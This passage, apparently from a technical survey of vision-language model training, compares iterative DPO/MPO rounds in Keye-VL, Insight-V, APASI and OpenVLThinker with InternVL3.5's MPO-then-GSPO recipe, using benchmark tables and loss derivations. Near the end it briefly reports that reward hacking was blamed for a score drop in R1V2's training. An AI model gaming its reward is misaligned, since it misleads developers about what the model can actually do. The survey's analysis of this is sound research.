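The Keye team writes that the rounds also improve the model's choice of when to reason. The cold start introduces this choice with 20,000 examples that begin by briefly assessing how hard the question is. In two published examples, the finished model decides to answer directly when asked for the missing side of a right triangle and to reason about the area between two semicircles. According to the model card, Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL* (2025), users can force either mode with a command in the prompt, and otherwise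 the model decides.

The team does not explain how iterative alignment teaches the model to choose between answering directly and reasoning first, but preference pairs could teach it. If a direct answer is correct and a reasoned one repeats itself, MPO makes the model more likely to answer similar questions directly. If the direct answer is wrong and the reasoned one is correct, MPO makes reasoning more likely. When both answers use the same mode, the words that select the mode have the same log-ratio in each, so they cancel in the DPO part of the loss.

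This puts the two aims in conflict. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones when they ran it without random sampling. If loops are common among the rejected answers, the rounds may teach the model to avoid reasoning on the hard questions that need it most. A judge that prefers long answers would instead encourage reasoning where it isn't needed.

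The finished model seems to reason too rarely. The Keye team measured how often it chose to reason on four tests, and also published its scores when it chose for itself and when it always reasoned:

| Test | Answers with reasoning | Score, model chooses | Score, always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 35% | 75.2 | 80.7 |
| MMStar | 34% | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| HallusionBench | 8% | 57.2 | 67.0 |
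| OCRBench | 0% | 85.3 | 85.1 |

On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, answering directly saved computation without lowering accuracy. On HallusionBench, the model skipped reasoning for 92% of the questions, although it scored almost 10 points higher when it always reasoned. The gap was larger on MathVerse, where the model scored 40.8 when it chose whether to reason and 59.8 when it always reasoned. The team describes the losses on most tests as slight, but these two are large. Letting the model choose improved results on a few tests, including LongVideoBench (64.8 against 62.8).

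In *R-4B*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2025) credit Keye-VL with the first attempt to let a multimodal model choose between reasoning and answering directly, but they consider its assessment of difficulty imprecise and note that writing it uses extra tokens. Their own 4-billion-parameter model learned to choose through a version of GRPO that samples both reasoned and direct answers to every prompt. Letting it choose lowered its score by only 1.7 points on MathVista and 2.2 on MathVerse. The choice may be harder to learn for videos, because few video questions require long reasoning, as *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) notes.

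### Evidence for the repeated rounds

The Keye team measured the effects of two of the earlier steps. The cold start improved MathVista by 7.9% with reasoning, and reinforcement learning improved the average over ten tests by 2.2% with reasoning and 1.4% without. The team gives no comparison for iterative alignment in the report's discussion or appendix, and it does not publish the repetition rate before or after the rounds, the number of rounds, or the number of prompts and answers. The central claim, that repeated MPO corrects repetition and faulty logic, therefore has no direct support. InternVL2 gave 16.4% unusable answers after DPO and 0.3% with MPO, which makes the claim plausible. But MPO prevented damage from DPO in that case, while in Keye-VL it has to repair a model that already went through MPO and GRPO.

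It is also unclear whether the team updated the reference model between rounds. As with TR-DPO, updating it would mean that the DPO loss no longer accounts for any earlier fall in the probability of good answers. But it would also give the model more freedom to improve, so neither choice is clearly better.

Human evaluation gives some indirect evidence about repetition. Three annotators scored each of the finished model's answers to 150 video and 150 image questions, and average fluency was 4.89 on both sets. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 and an answer that collapsed into repetition scores 1, at most four of the 150 answers in each set (about 3%) can have collapsed, so repetition is rare in the finished model on questions like these. But the scores reflect the whole training recipe, not MPO alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered without reasoning, scored 4.89 on videos and 4.94 on images. MiMo-VL-7B,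 which reasoned first as Keye-VL did, scored lower, at 4.79 and 4.72.

The evidence on reasoning is weaker still. Keye-VL's correctness score was the highest of the four models on images (4.05) but slightly below Qwen2.5-VL-7B's on videos (3.34 against 3.41). It did well on public video tests, scoring 57.6 on Video-MMMU, which tests learning from educational videos, against 48.9 for the next-best open model in the comparison. But it scored below MiMo-VL-7B on all seven tests of mathematics and logic, including 46.0 against 60.4 on MathVision. The team lists problems that require rigorous logical chains among the model's weaknesses.

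More rounds can also make a model worse. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) tested repeated DPO on mathematics with the text model Llama-3.1-8B, sampling 16 answers per prompt. Accuracy fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. The paper proposes that larger samples include more solutions that reach the right answer through invented reasoning, and that these then count as good examples. A method that sampled only two or three answers and filtered out lucky guesses improved from 19.8% to 22.2% over the same four rounds. These differences are small, but they suggest that careful scoring matters more than a large number of candidates.

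## Insight-V, APASI and OpenVLThinker: what each training round adds

Kuaishou repeated MPO for several rounds on Keye-VL but published no comparison of the model before and after those rounds. Three smaller experiments provide some comparisons of this kind. *Insight-V* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used iterative DPO to improve long visual reasoning. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented APASI, a method in which a model inserts false sentences into its own image descriptions and is then trained to prefer the originals. *OpenVLThinker* (Deng, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) alternated SFT with GRPO and used no preference pairs.

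Iterative DPO, which lies between offline and online DPO, runs DPO several times with new pairs each time. In each round, the current model $M_t$ answers a set of prompts, a judge or a rule turns the answers into pairs $D_t$, and DPO on these pairs produces $M_{t+1}$, which generates the answers for the next round.

### Why stored pairs go out of date

Suppose a model mentions a nonexistent sink in 30% of its kitchen descriptions and misreads the clock in 10%. Pairs built from these answers contain three sink errors for every clock error. If the first round cuts the sink error rate to 3% and doesn't change the clock error rate, new answers will contain about three clock errors for every sink error, but the stored pairs will still contain mostly sink errors. DPO partly adjusts, because its gradient shrinks on pairs the model already ranks correctly, but it cannot supply examples of mistakes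 that the data lacks.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025; not the RLAIF-V team) gives two mathematical reasons to prefer a model's own fresh answers. One comes from the derivation of DPO, where the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a weight that depends on the reward. An answer that the reference model almost never writes therefore stays rare. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of one point multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A correction from GPT-4 that the model would write once in a billion attempts would still appear only about once in 45,000 after training.

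Taken literally, this argument would also rule out DPO on the model's own answers, which clearly works, because any particular 100-token answer is extremely improbable. Training on someone else's answer can also make the facts in it more likely in the model's own wording. The argument is best read as a warning about answers whose content, not just phrasing, is foreign to the model.

The other reason is the effect on individual words. Suppose the model gives 90% probability to an invented word, 9% to the correct one and 1% to a third. If the rejected answer comes from a different model and contains the third word, training against that word mostly raises the probability of the invented one, through the squeezing effect. If the rejected answer is the model's own and contains the invented word, a gradient step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 88.2%, 10.7% and 1.1%, so the invented word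 becomes less likely and the correct one more likely.

Yu and colleagues state more generally that training on other models' answers can never reduce the invented word's lead over a correct one. But they exclude the word that the training example contains, so the result does not cover a stored chosen answer that includes the correct word. In that case, DPO directly raises the correct word's probability.

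### How repeated rounds can do harm

Each round's new answers need new labels, so the judge can repeat the same mistake every round. For example, a judge might overlook an error that appears in 10% of a model's answers, and be twice as likely to choose each of these answers because they are longer. If the model learns to write answers in the proportions in which the judge chose them, the share with the error rises to 18% after one round, 31% after two and 47% after three.

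Yu and colleagues point to a related weakness in methods that only rank answers. The better of two answers can still contain a hallucination, which training then reinforces. They use a classifier that sees the image and the known correct answer, and labels each response as hallucinated or not. They choose the response with the lowest probability of hallucination, if it is below 50%, and reject the one with the highest, if it is above 50%. If all the responses to a prompt fall on one side, they drop the prompt. The loss also gives less weight to pairs that the model strongly ranks the other way, since some may be mislabelled. Several rounds of this cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by about half, but that figure covers the whole method and doesn't show how much the repeated rounds contributed.

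Repeated rounds can also make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, because training moves probability toward the kinds of answers that earlier rounds preferred. More prompts then produce only right or only wrong answers, which cannot form pairs, the same problem that makes advantages vanish in GRPO. The questions that still produce pairs are the hardest ones and those with a wrong answer key.

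### The three experiments side by side

All three teams ran three rounds on models of about 7 billion parameters.

| | Insight-V | APASI | OpenVLThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The team's own, built on Qwen2.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Training in each round | DPO with an SFT loss | DPO | SFT, then GRPO |
| Data in each round | About 15,000 pairs | About 23,000 pairs | 3,000 solutions for SFT and 9,000 questions for GRPO |
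| Measure | Average of four tests | Object HalBench, hallucinated descriptions (%), lower is better | MathVista |
| Before the rounds | 62.1 | 51.0 | 68.5 |
| After one round | 62.7 | 46.4 | About 68.6 |
| After three rounds | 63.3 | 31.7 | 72.3 |

Two of the one-round figures are indirect. The 46.4 comes from a separate APASI run with the first round's settings, and the 68.6 is the sum of two results that OpenVLThinker reports. Insight-V reports no second-round score, and APASI and OpenVLThinker show theirs only in charts.

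### Insight-V: iterative DPO for long visual reasoning

Insight-V trains two models from the same base. The reasoning model writes a long chain of steps. The summary model takes the question and the chain, assesses how much to rely on the chain, and gives the answer. SFT trained both models for these roles, and the summary model's data deliberately included flawed chains. Only the reasoning model then went through DPO.

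In each round, the reasoning model writes 16 chains for every question. A strong language model such as Qwen2.5-72B then scores all the chains together, given the question and the correct answer. Chains that score above 85 out of 100 can become chosen answers. The rejected answer is a chain that scores around 25 rather than the worst one, so that the model doesn't simply learn to spot an obvious pattern. Training adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, which makes the combined loss similar to MPO without the quality loss.

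Qwen2.5-72B is a text model, so it judges each chain without the image. A chain that misreads a chart but still reaches the correct answer could therefore score highly in every round. Such judging errors could accumulate, and the published scores don't show whether they did.

The table gives the results for the stronger of the team's two base models. The second row is a control in which the team trained on 15,000 pairs from the RLAIF-V dataset.

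| Training | MMMU | ChartQA | MathVista | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 49.7 | 81.2 | 58.7 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| One round, RLAIF-V pairs | 49.5 | 81.4 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 62.3 |
| One round, own pairs | 50.8 | 80.8 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 62.7 |
| Three rounds, own pairs | 50.2 | 81.5 | 59.9 | 61.5 | 63.3 |

The first round added 0.6 points, and the next two together added another 0.6, an average of 0.3 each. Most of the later gain comes from MMStar. MMMU fell by 0.6 points, or about five questions out of 900. With only one score per setting, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

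Training on the model's own pairs gave a score 0.4 points higher than training on the same number of RLAIF-V pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that the model's own answers are more effective than outside data. But the RLAIF-V pairs were designed to reduce hallucination, and these tests mostly measure reasoning, so the pairs' subject matter could also explain the difference.

Three rounds also use about 45,000 pairs and three times as many updates as one round. Insight-V did not compare them with one round on 45,000 pairs from the first model, or with three passes over the first 15,000. Either comparison would have shown whether the extra 0.6 points needed fresh answers or only more training. The summary model has also learned to disregard bad reasoning chains, so it may hide some of the reasoning model's improvement.

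The weaker base model, LLaVA-NeXT with 8 billion parameters, gained more. Its average over seven tests rose from 44.5 to 47.2 after three rounds, while the stronger model's rose from 50.7 to 51.6. There is no one-round score for LLaVA-NeXT.

### APASI: inserting hallucinations at a falling rate

APASI needs no judge to compare answers, because it creates the worse answer by altering the better one. The model first describes each image, and this description becomes the chosen answer. The pipeline then replaces some of the description's sentences with invented ones to make the rejected answer.

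The invented sentences imitate the hallucinations that models produce on their own. The pipeline records which objects the model tends to mention together across all the descriptions. For each sentence it replaces, it picks an object that is missing from the description but often accompanies the objects in it. It adds this object to a stock opening such as "There is a", and the model completes the sentence without seeing the image. In one example, a man is holding a kite in a courtyard, and the inserted sentence adds a nearby table that might be for holding the kite. The pipeline is more likely to replace later sentences because hallucinations are more common toward the end of a description.

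Naming the object was essential. When the model wrote the replacement sentence without a named object, training raised the share of hallucinated descriptions on Object HalBench from 51.0% to 66.7%. Lu and colleagues explain that the model often writes something true in this case, which makes the preference pair invalid. Dropout NTP also completes text without the image and names no object, yet it helped InternVL2. It rewrites half of the answer, which gives the model many more chances to make an error than rewriting a single sentence does.

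Some APASI pairs must be wrong, because the pipeline checks that the added object is missing from the description but not that it is missing from the picture. If a picture of a courtyard contains a table that the model failed to mention, and the pipeline adds a table to the description, training makes a true statement less likely.

The share of replaced sentences follows a curriculum, falling from 60% in the first round to 40% in the second and 20% in the third. A typical description has five or six sentences, so this means replacing about three, then two, then one. The pairs become harder to tell apart as the model improves. The next table compares three rounds of this curriculum with single rounds at the 20% rate.

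| Training | Pairs | Object HalBench, descriptions (%) | MMBench | MMVet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.0 | 62.3 | 30.5 | 63.4 |
| One round | 23,000 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 33.5 | 67.3 |
| Three rounds | 3 × 23,000 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 34.4 | 71.2 |
| One round, more images | 130,000 | 23.2 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 70.1 |

The fairest one-round baseline is 38.1%, which came from a rate of 20%, the best rate for a single round. A single round at 60%, the curriculum's opening rate, gave a worse result of 46.4%. Compared with the 38.1% baseline, the two additional rounds improved the result by 6.4 points.

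The run with 130,000 pairs did much better on hallucination, but it used almost twice as many pairs as the three rounds together. Single rounds with 6,000, 23,000 and 130,000 pairs gave 46.0%, 38.1% and 23.2%. Interpolating between the last two on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate of about 29% for a single round with 69,000 pairs, slightly better than three rounds with the same total. The larger dataset has new images, whereas the three rounds reuse the same ones, so new images seem at least as useful for reducing hallucination as new answers to old images. On MMVet and LLaVA-Bench, however, the three rounds scored higher than even the run with 130,000 pairs.

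Lu and colleagues tested the curriculum with equal data over three rounds, comparing its falling rate with constant rates of 60% and 20% and a rate that rose from 20% to 60%. On MMVet, scores with the falling rate rose steadily and finished highest, while the others fluctuated. This is evidence for the curriculum's order of difficulty, but it doesn't show that the answers had to be fresh, because all four versions generated new answers in each round. To test that, they would also have needed a run that trained three times as long on the first 23,000 pairs.

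Another test is relevant to the concern about errors in chosen answers. Using the dataset's reference descriptions instead of the model's own for one round left the hallucination rate at 38.1%. Either the errors in the model's descriptions did little harm, or removing them helped but switching to text the model had not written cancelled the benefit. Errors that are harmless in one round could still build up over several.

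Generating fresh pairs takes less compute here than in a method with a judge. On eight V100 GPUs, generating the data took 163 minutes per round and training took about 360.

### OpenVLThinker: alternating SFT and GRPO

GRPO already trains on new answers at every step. OpenVLThinker's rounds differ in the worked solutions that the model learns from in SFT before GRPO begins.

For the first round, Qwen2.5-VL-7B described each image in words, and the text-only reasoning model QwQ-32B solved the problem from the description. Deng and colleagues kept the shortest solution that reached the correct answer. Many of these solutions still went over the same point repeatedly, often starting with "Wait", partly because the description had left out something the question asked about. SFT on these solutions lowered the MathVista score from 68.5 to 57.5 and made the model repeat itself. Leaving out solutions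 over 500 words gave 58.7. Cutting each solution off where the repeated reflections began, while keeping its final answer, gave 63.4.

GRPO then added 5.2 points, which brought the model back to about its starting score. Nearly all of the final 3.8-point gain on MathVista therefore came in the second and third rounds. In those rounds, the model from the previous round generated the 3,000 solutions, and unlike QwQ-32B, it took the images as input.

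Each round of OpenVLThinker starts again from the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and only the set of solutions passes from one round to the next. The final model has had one round of training, like the first, so longer training of the same weights cannot explain why it is better. The other two experiments lack this control.

It is less clear that the solutions helped because they were fresh. Between the first and second rounds, the model writing them changed from one that could not see the image to one that could, an improvement that happens only once. The team also writes that its questions became harder over time, so the rounds may have differed in that way too. Comparing the second and third rounds avoids this change of model, but the only evidence there is a single small step in a chart.

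Compute is not equal either. One round took about 20 hours of GRPO, 8 hours of generating solutions and half an hour of SFT. Deng and colleagues did not test whether 60 hours of GRPO in a single round would have done as well. As an outside comparison, they cite VLAA-Thinker-7B, which started from the same base model and had one round of training on 150,000 examples. Over six tests, VLAA-Thinker averaged 46.6, OpenVLThinker 47.9 and the base model 45.6. They count 12,000 examples for OpenVLThinker, but training it took three rounds of that size. The two recipes also differ in much more than the number of rounds.

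Of these experiments, OpenVLThinker's come closest to measuring repetition by round. The model's reasoning grew much longer in the first round, then somewhat shorter in each of the next two, while accuracy rose. Deng and colleagues think the later models repeat their reflections less, but they did not count repetitions, and preferring short solutions when collecting the SFT data would also shorten the reasoning. Still, they tested the model with almost no random sampling, where Pipis and colleagues found loops to be most common, so serious looping should have made the reasoning noticeably longer.

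### Renewing the reference model between rounds

Wang and colleagues found that TR-DPO, which replaces the reference model every few steps, did badly with chain-of-thought answers in their InternVL2 experiments, so they recommended keeping the reference frozen. Iterative DPO involves the same choice between rounds, since the second round's reference can be either the original model or the model that the first round produced.

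The derivation of DPO shows what is at stake. Suppose the reward $r$ stays the same and every round reaches its ideal policy. If the reference is always the original model $\pi_0$, each round has the same ideal policy, and repeating the round only helps the model get closer to it. If each round uses the previous model as its reference, the weights multiply, and after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x,v) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x,v)\, e^{\,T\,r(x,v,y)/\beta}$$

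Three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ then have the same ideal result as one round with $\beta \approx 0.033$. Renewing the reference loosens the limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. That helps if good answers were rare in the original model, the problem Yu and colleagues describe. It also lets a judge's bias compound, as in the example where the share of answers with an overlooked error grew from 10% to 47%. A single round with a smaller $\beta$ would be a useful control for any experiment that renews the reference.

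Renewing the reference model each round also means that the log-ratio no longer includes drops from earlier rounds. If a good answer's log-probability falls by 10 in each of three rounds, its log-ratio reaches −30 against the original model but never falls below −10 against a renewed reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the anchor loss from mDPO would be 3.05 with the original reference and 1.31 with the renewed one. An SFT loss like the one in Insight-V uses no reference, so renewal does not weaken it.

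TR-DPO updated the reference within a training run while the pairs stayed the same. In iterative DPO, the pairs also change between rounds. The current model writes the new chosen answers, and old answers that have become unlikely drop out of the data. The TR-DPO result is therefore weak evidence against renewing the reference between rounds.

Insight-V does not specify which reference model it used. APASI says the reference is usually the model's initial checkpoint, which could mean the checkpoint at the start of each round or at the start of the whole process. Neither paper compares the two choices, so their gains show that repeated rounds can work, but not which reference works better.

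HAIT, a self-play method for image captions, trains a model to prefer human captions to its own. The reference model is an earlier copy of the model being trained, renewed every ten training steps. HAIT removes the words the two captions share before comparing them, so that training concentrates on the differences. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 71.6 on five text-only tests before this training and 72.0 after SFT and a first pass of HAIT. It scored 71.9, 72.1 and 72.0 after the next three iterations. Evidently, frequent renewal doesn't have to damage general ability when the model keeps writing new answers. But HAIT combines this comparison with other rewards, and these tests don't cover long reasoning about images, where TR-DPO failed.

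OpenVLThinker discards the trained model after each round and keeps only its solutions. This removes any damage to the weights, although errors in the solutions can still carry over to the next round. Wolf and colleagues found in text models that restarting was safer than continuing from the trained model but left less room to improve. OpenVLThinker still improved over three rounds, but it had to repeat all of GRPO in each one.

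## InternVL3.5: MPO first, online reinforcement learning second

Online reinforcement learning has the model generate new training answers at every step instead of once a round, which takes a lot of compute. InternVL3.5, a family of open models that Shanghai AI Laboratory released in August 2025, uses it only after a stage that takes less compute. After SFT, each model trains on stored answers with MPO, then on fresh ones with GSPO, the variant of GRPO that weights whole answers. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this sequence Cascade RL in *InternVL3.5*. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with each method alone, whereas the Skywork R1V2 paper had no run with online training alone.

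### From InternVL3 to Cascade RL

InternVL3, released in April 2025, went through SFT and then MPO, with no online stage. In *InternVL3*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that they added MPO to narrow the train-test gap that SFT leaves. According to InternVL's training guide, the MMPR dataset had about 3 million pairs by then, and training used about 400,000 of them.

InternVL3.5's MPO stage uses about 200,000 preference pairs from the MMPR-v1.2 dataset. The SFT stage before it uses 56 million samples and already includes long worked-out reasoning. The GSPO stage uses about 70,000 prompts and has no reference model, so only GSPO's clipping limits how far each update can move the policy.

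### How GSPO weights whole answers

Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba introduced GSPO in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), a month before InternVL3.5 came out. Online methods usually generate a large batch of answers and then update the model on it in several steps, so after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. GRPO and GSPO both measure this drift as the ratio of a text's new probability to its old one, and ignore text whose ratio has already moved too far in the direction of the update.

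GRPO calculates a separate ratio for each token. GSPO calculates one for the whole answer $y_i$:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x,v)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer, and $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps long and short answers on the same scale. GSPO then maximizes

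$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(s_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\varepsilon_1,\, 1+\varepsilon_2)\, A_i\big)\right]$$

where $A_i$ is the same group-relative advantage as in GRPO, and the clip function limits the ratio to a narrow range around 1. In the gradient, every token of an answer gets the weight $s_i A_i / |y_i|$. GRPO has the token's own ratio in place of $s_i$.

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and all but one or two have a ratio of exactly 1. The table shows the ratio that multiplies each token's gradient under the clipping ranges from Zheng and colleagues' experiments (0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO, 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO).

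| Answer | Tokens that changed | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One, with ratio 1.4 | Drops that token, weights the other 999 at 1 | Weights all 1,000 tokens at 1.0003 |
| Correct | Two, each with ratio 1.4 | Drops those two tokens | Drops the whole answer, because $s_i$ is 1.0007 |
| Wrong | One, with ratio 5 | Weights that token at 5, the others at 1 | Weights all 1,000 tokens at 1.0016 |

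Zheng and colleagues argue that a ratio based on a single sampled token cannot correct for drift as intended, and that GRPO's unequal weights add noise that builds up over long answers. They compared GSPO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a text model. GSPO reached better results with the same compute, even though it discarded about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token activates only some parts of the network, called experts. After each update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer changed, which made the token ratios change abruptly. GRPO needed an extra procedure that replayed the old choice of experts, while GSPO trained stably without it. Three of the nine InternVL3.5 models, including the largest, are mixtures of experts.

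The clipping may matter more than the ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested a version of GSPO on the same Qwen model with and without $s_i$ as a weight, keeping the clipping in both, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising if the clipping is as narrow as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, where a correct answer that isn't dropped has a weight of at most 1.0004.

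*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that using one ratio for all tokens hides which ones deserve credit, and that the clipping can slow learning. But GRPO doesn't identify the important tokens either, since it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Wang and colleagues report that GSPO was more effective for both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models, but they publish no comparison with GRPO.

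### Choosing prompts of medium difficulty

For the online stage, the InternVL3.5 team calculated what share of the answers stored in MMPR-v1.2 was correct for each question. They kept questions with a share between 20% and 80%, then added material from other recent datasets.

This reduces the problem of vanishing advantages before training starts. With eight answers per prompt, even a question at the 80% limit gets both right and wrong answers 83% of the time. R1V2's replay buffer dealt with the same problem during training.

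The filter takes almost no extra compute because the answers already exist. But it measures difficulty for the models that generated those answers, not for the model in training. The 241-billion-parameter model might solve 97% of the time a question that those models solved half the time, and then only 22% of the groups for that question would be mixed. The same question could be far too hard for the 1-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues do not compare filtered prompts with unfiltered ones, so it is unclear how much the filter helps.

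### What each stage costs and adds

The main comparison starts from the 8-billion-parameter model after SFT. The table shows the average score on seven reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics, and separate scores for four of them. WeMath tests mathematics, and LogicVista tests logical reasoning with images.

| Training after SFT | GPU hours | Average | MMMU | MathVision | WeMath | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
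| None | | 53.6 | 68.1 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| MPO | 300 | 56.3 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| GSPO, one pass | 5,500 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 54.8 |
| GSPO, two passes | 11,000 | 58.2 | 72.0 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 57.3 |

MPO achieves almost three quarters of the gain of one GSPO pass with about a twentieth of the compute. MPO takes about 5 GPU-seconds per pair, while GSPO takes nearly 5 GPU-minutes per prompt because the model must generate several answers before it can be trained on them. Wang and colleagues emphasize that Cascade RL takes half the GPU hours of GSPO, meaning the run with two passes. Compared with one pass of GSPO, Cascade RL takes 5% more GPU hours and scores 3.0 points higher.

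The gains from the two stages are almost exactly additive. One pass of GSPO adds 3.7 points to the SFT model and 4.0 to the MPO model. With one run of each, a difference of 0.3 points is too small to show that MPO makes GSPO work better, but the comparison does show that GSPO doesn't make MPO redundant. A second pass of GSPO adds only 0.9 points, mostly from WeMath, and the average of the other six tests rises by less than 0.2.

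MPO's 300 hours almost certainly exclude the time spent generating the stored answers. Those hours and GSPO's 5,500 add up to exactly the 5,800 given for Cascade RL, and Wang and colleagues say they reused existing answers to avoid sampling new ones. GSPO's hours do include generating answers throughout training. A developer who had to build MMPR-v1.2 first would therefore need more hours than the table suggests.

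Even so, Cascade RL would probably remain the better choice. Sampling would have to take 5,200 GPU hours before Cascade RL used as many GPU hours as two passes of GSPO, and Cascade RL would still score 2.1 points higher. A developer could also reuse the sampled answers for several models, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did. The runs with GSPO alone also benefit from these answers, which the team used to filter the prompts.

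InternVL3.5 lacks a control that applies SFT to the chosen answers and then GSPO. MPO includes an SFT loss, and SFT alone accounted for most of InternVL2's gain on MathVista, so it is unclear how much of MPO's contribution here depends on rejected answers.

### Gains from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters

The team repeated the two-stage recipe at other sizes and published scores after each stage for eight of the nine models. Each score is an average over the same seven tests. In the names of the mixture-of-experts models, the number after "A" is how many billions of parameters are active for each token.

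| Model | After SFT | After MPO | After GSPO | Gain from MPO | Gain from GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.7 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 2B | 38.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| 4B | 49.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 8B | 53.6 | 56.3 | 60.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 14B | 54.9 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 30B-A3B | 52.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 38B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 241B-A28B | 60.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

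Both stages raise the average score at every model size, which is better evidence than any single run. Neither gain shows a clear trend with size. The 2-billion-parameter model gains by far the most from GSPO, including 20.4 points on WeMath, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The averages hide a few losses. MPO lowered seven of the 56 individual scores:

| Model | Test | After SFT | After MPO | After GSPO |
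|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | LogicVista | 41.2 | 40.9 | 47.7 |
| 8B | MathVerse | 55.8 | 54.8 | 61.5 |
| 14B | WeMath | 45.7 | 45.2 | 58.7 |
| 30B-A3B | MMMU | 72.3 | 71.7 | 75.6 |
| 38B | MathVision | 58.2 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| 241B-A28B | MMMU | 76.2 | 76.0 | 77.7 |
| 241B-A28B | MathVision | 55.6 | 55.3 | 63.9 |

Most of these drops are small enough to be noise, and GSPO more than made up for all seven.

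GSPO's losses are more systematic, as all of them are on LogicVista. It lowered that score for five of the eight models, by up to 4.0 points, after MPO had raised it for all five. The 30-billion-parameter model ended slightly below its SFT score, at 55.7 compared with 56.4. One possible reason is that the online prompts concentrate on mathematics, but the paper doesn't give the mix of subjects.

Wang and colleagues attribute InternVL3.5's lead over InternVL3 mainly to Cascade RL. At 8 billion parameters, the average score rose 16.0 points, from 44.3 to 60.3, but 9.3 of those points were present after SFT, before Cascade RL began. InternVL3.5 has a newer language model and more reasoning data than InternVL3, which had already been through MPO. At the four other sizes the two families share, Cascade RL accounts for more than half of the increase.

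### The case for putting MPO first

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for the order, and their experiments test only part of one.

One reason for running MPO first is stability. InternVL3.5 argues that MPO reduces reward hacking because collecting answers and updating the model are separate steps. This is partly right, since a model that trains on stored answers cannot discover a new trick and be rewarded for it. But R1V2's MMMU score fell during a long MPO run on stored pairs, and the Skywork team attributed the drop to reward hacking. InternVL3.5 may be safer mainly because most of MMPR's pairs come from checking answers against a key, and because its MPO run is short. The InternVL3.5 team also reports that stronger models train more stably online, so starting with MPO makes the online stage, which uses GSPO, less sensitive to the choice of algorithm. The team publishes no training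 curves or repeated runs to support this.

Another reason is that different models can share the stored answers. MPO's gains at all eight sizes suggest that this works, at least within the InternVL family. Yu and colleagues had less success training Qwen3-VL on MMPR with plain DPO; the model converged slowly. Wang and colleagues did not try MPO on each InternVL3.5 model's own answers, so we don't know how much accuracy the models lose by sharing.

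The remaining reason for running MPO first is that the model should reach a higher ceiling in fewer online steps. The 8B comparison offers some support, since one pass of GSPO after MPO beats two passes of GSPO alone. But neither run reached a ceiling, the level at which further training stops helping. GSPO alone was still improving slowly after two passes, and the team did not run a second pass after MPO. GSPO adds about the same amount from either starting point, so MPO appears to give the model a head start rather than make it learn faster.

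The team also didn't try the reverse order, MPO after GSPO. This would take about the same compute and could repair faults that online training leaves behind. Kuaishou used MPO this way in Keye-VL. The InternVL3.5 results are good evidence for using both methods, but not for using MPO first.

### What later models kept

Shanghai AI Laboratory does not seem to have continued the recipe in its newer models. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a family of models for scientific work, lists SFT, reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, reinforcement learning for agents, and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers and learns from how a teacher model would have continued them. Intern-S2-Preview uses it to merge separately trained expert models into one. MPO is not among these stages, and a newer method called GEPO balances the different tasks.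 The models' new purpose may partly explain the change in recipe, since stored answers to single questions do little to teach a model to use tools over many steps.

In March 2026, *InternVL-U* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presented a model that also generates and edits images. It carries the InternVL name but is a different kind of model, not a direct successor to InternVL3.5. Tsinghua University's project page *Intern-VL Series* (2026) dates the series to 2022–2025.

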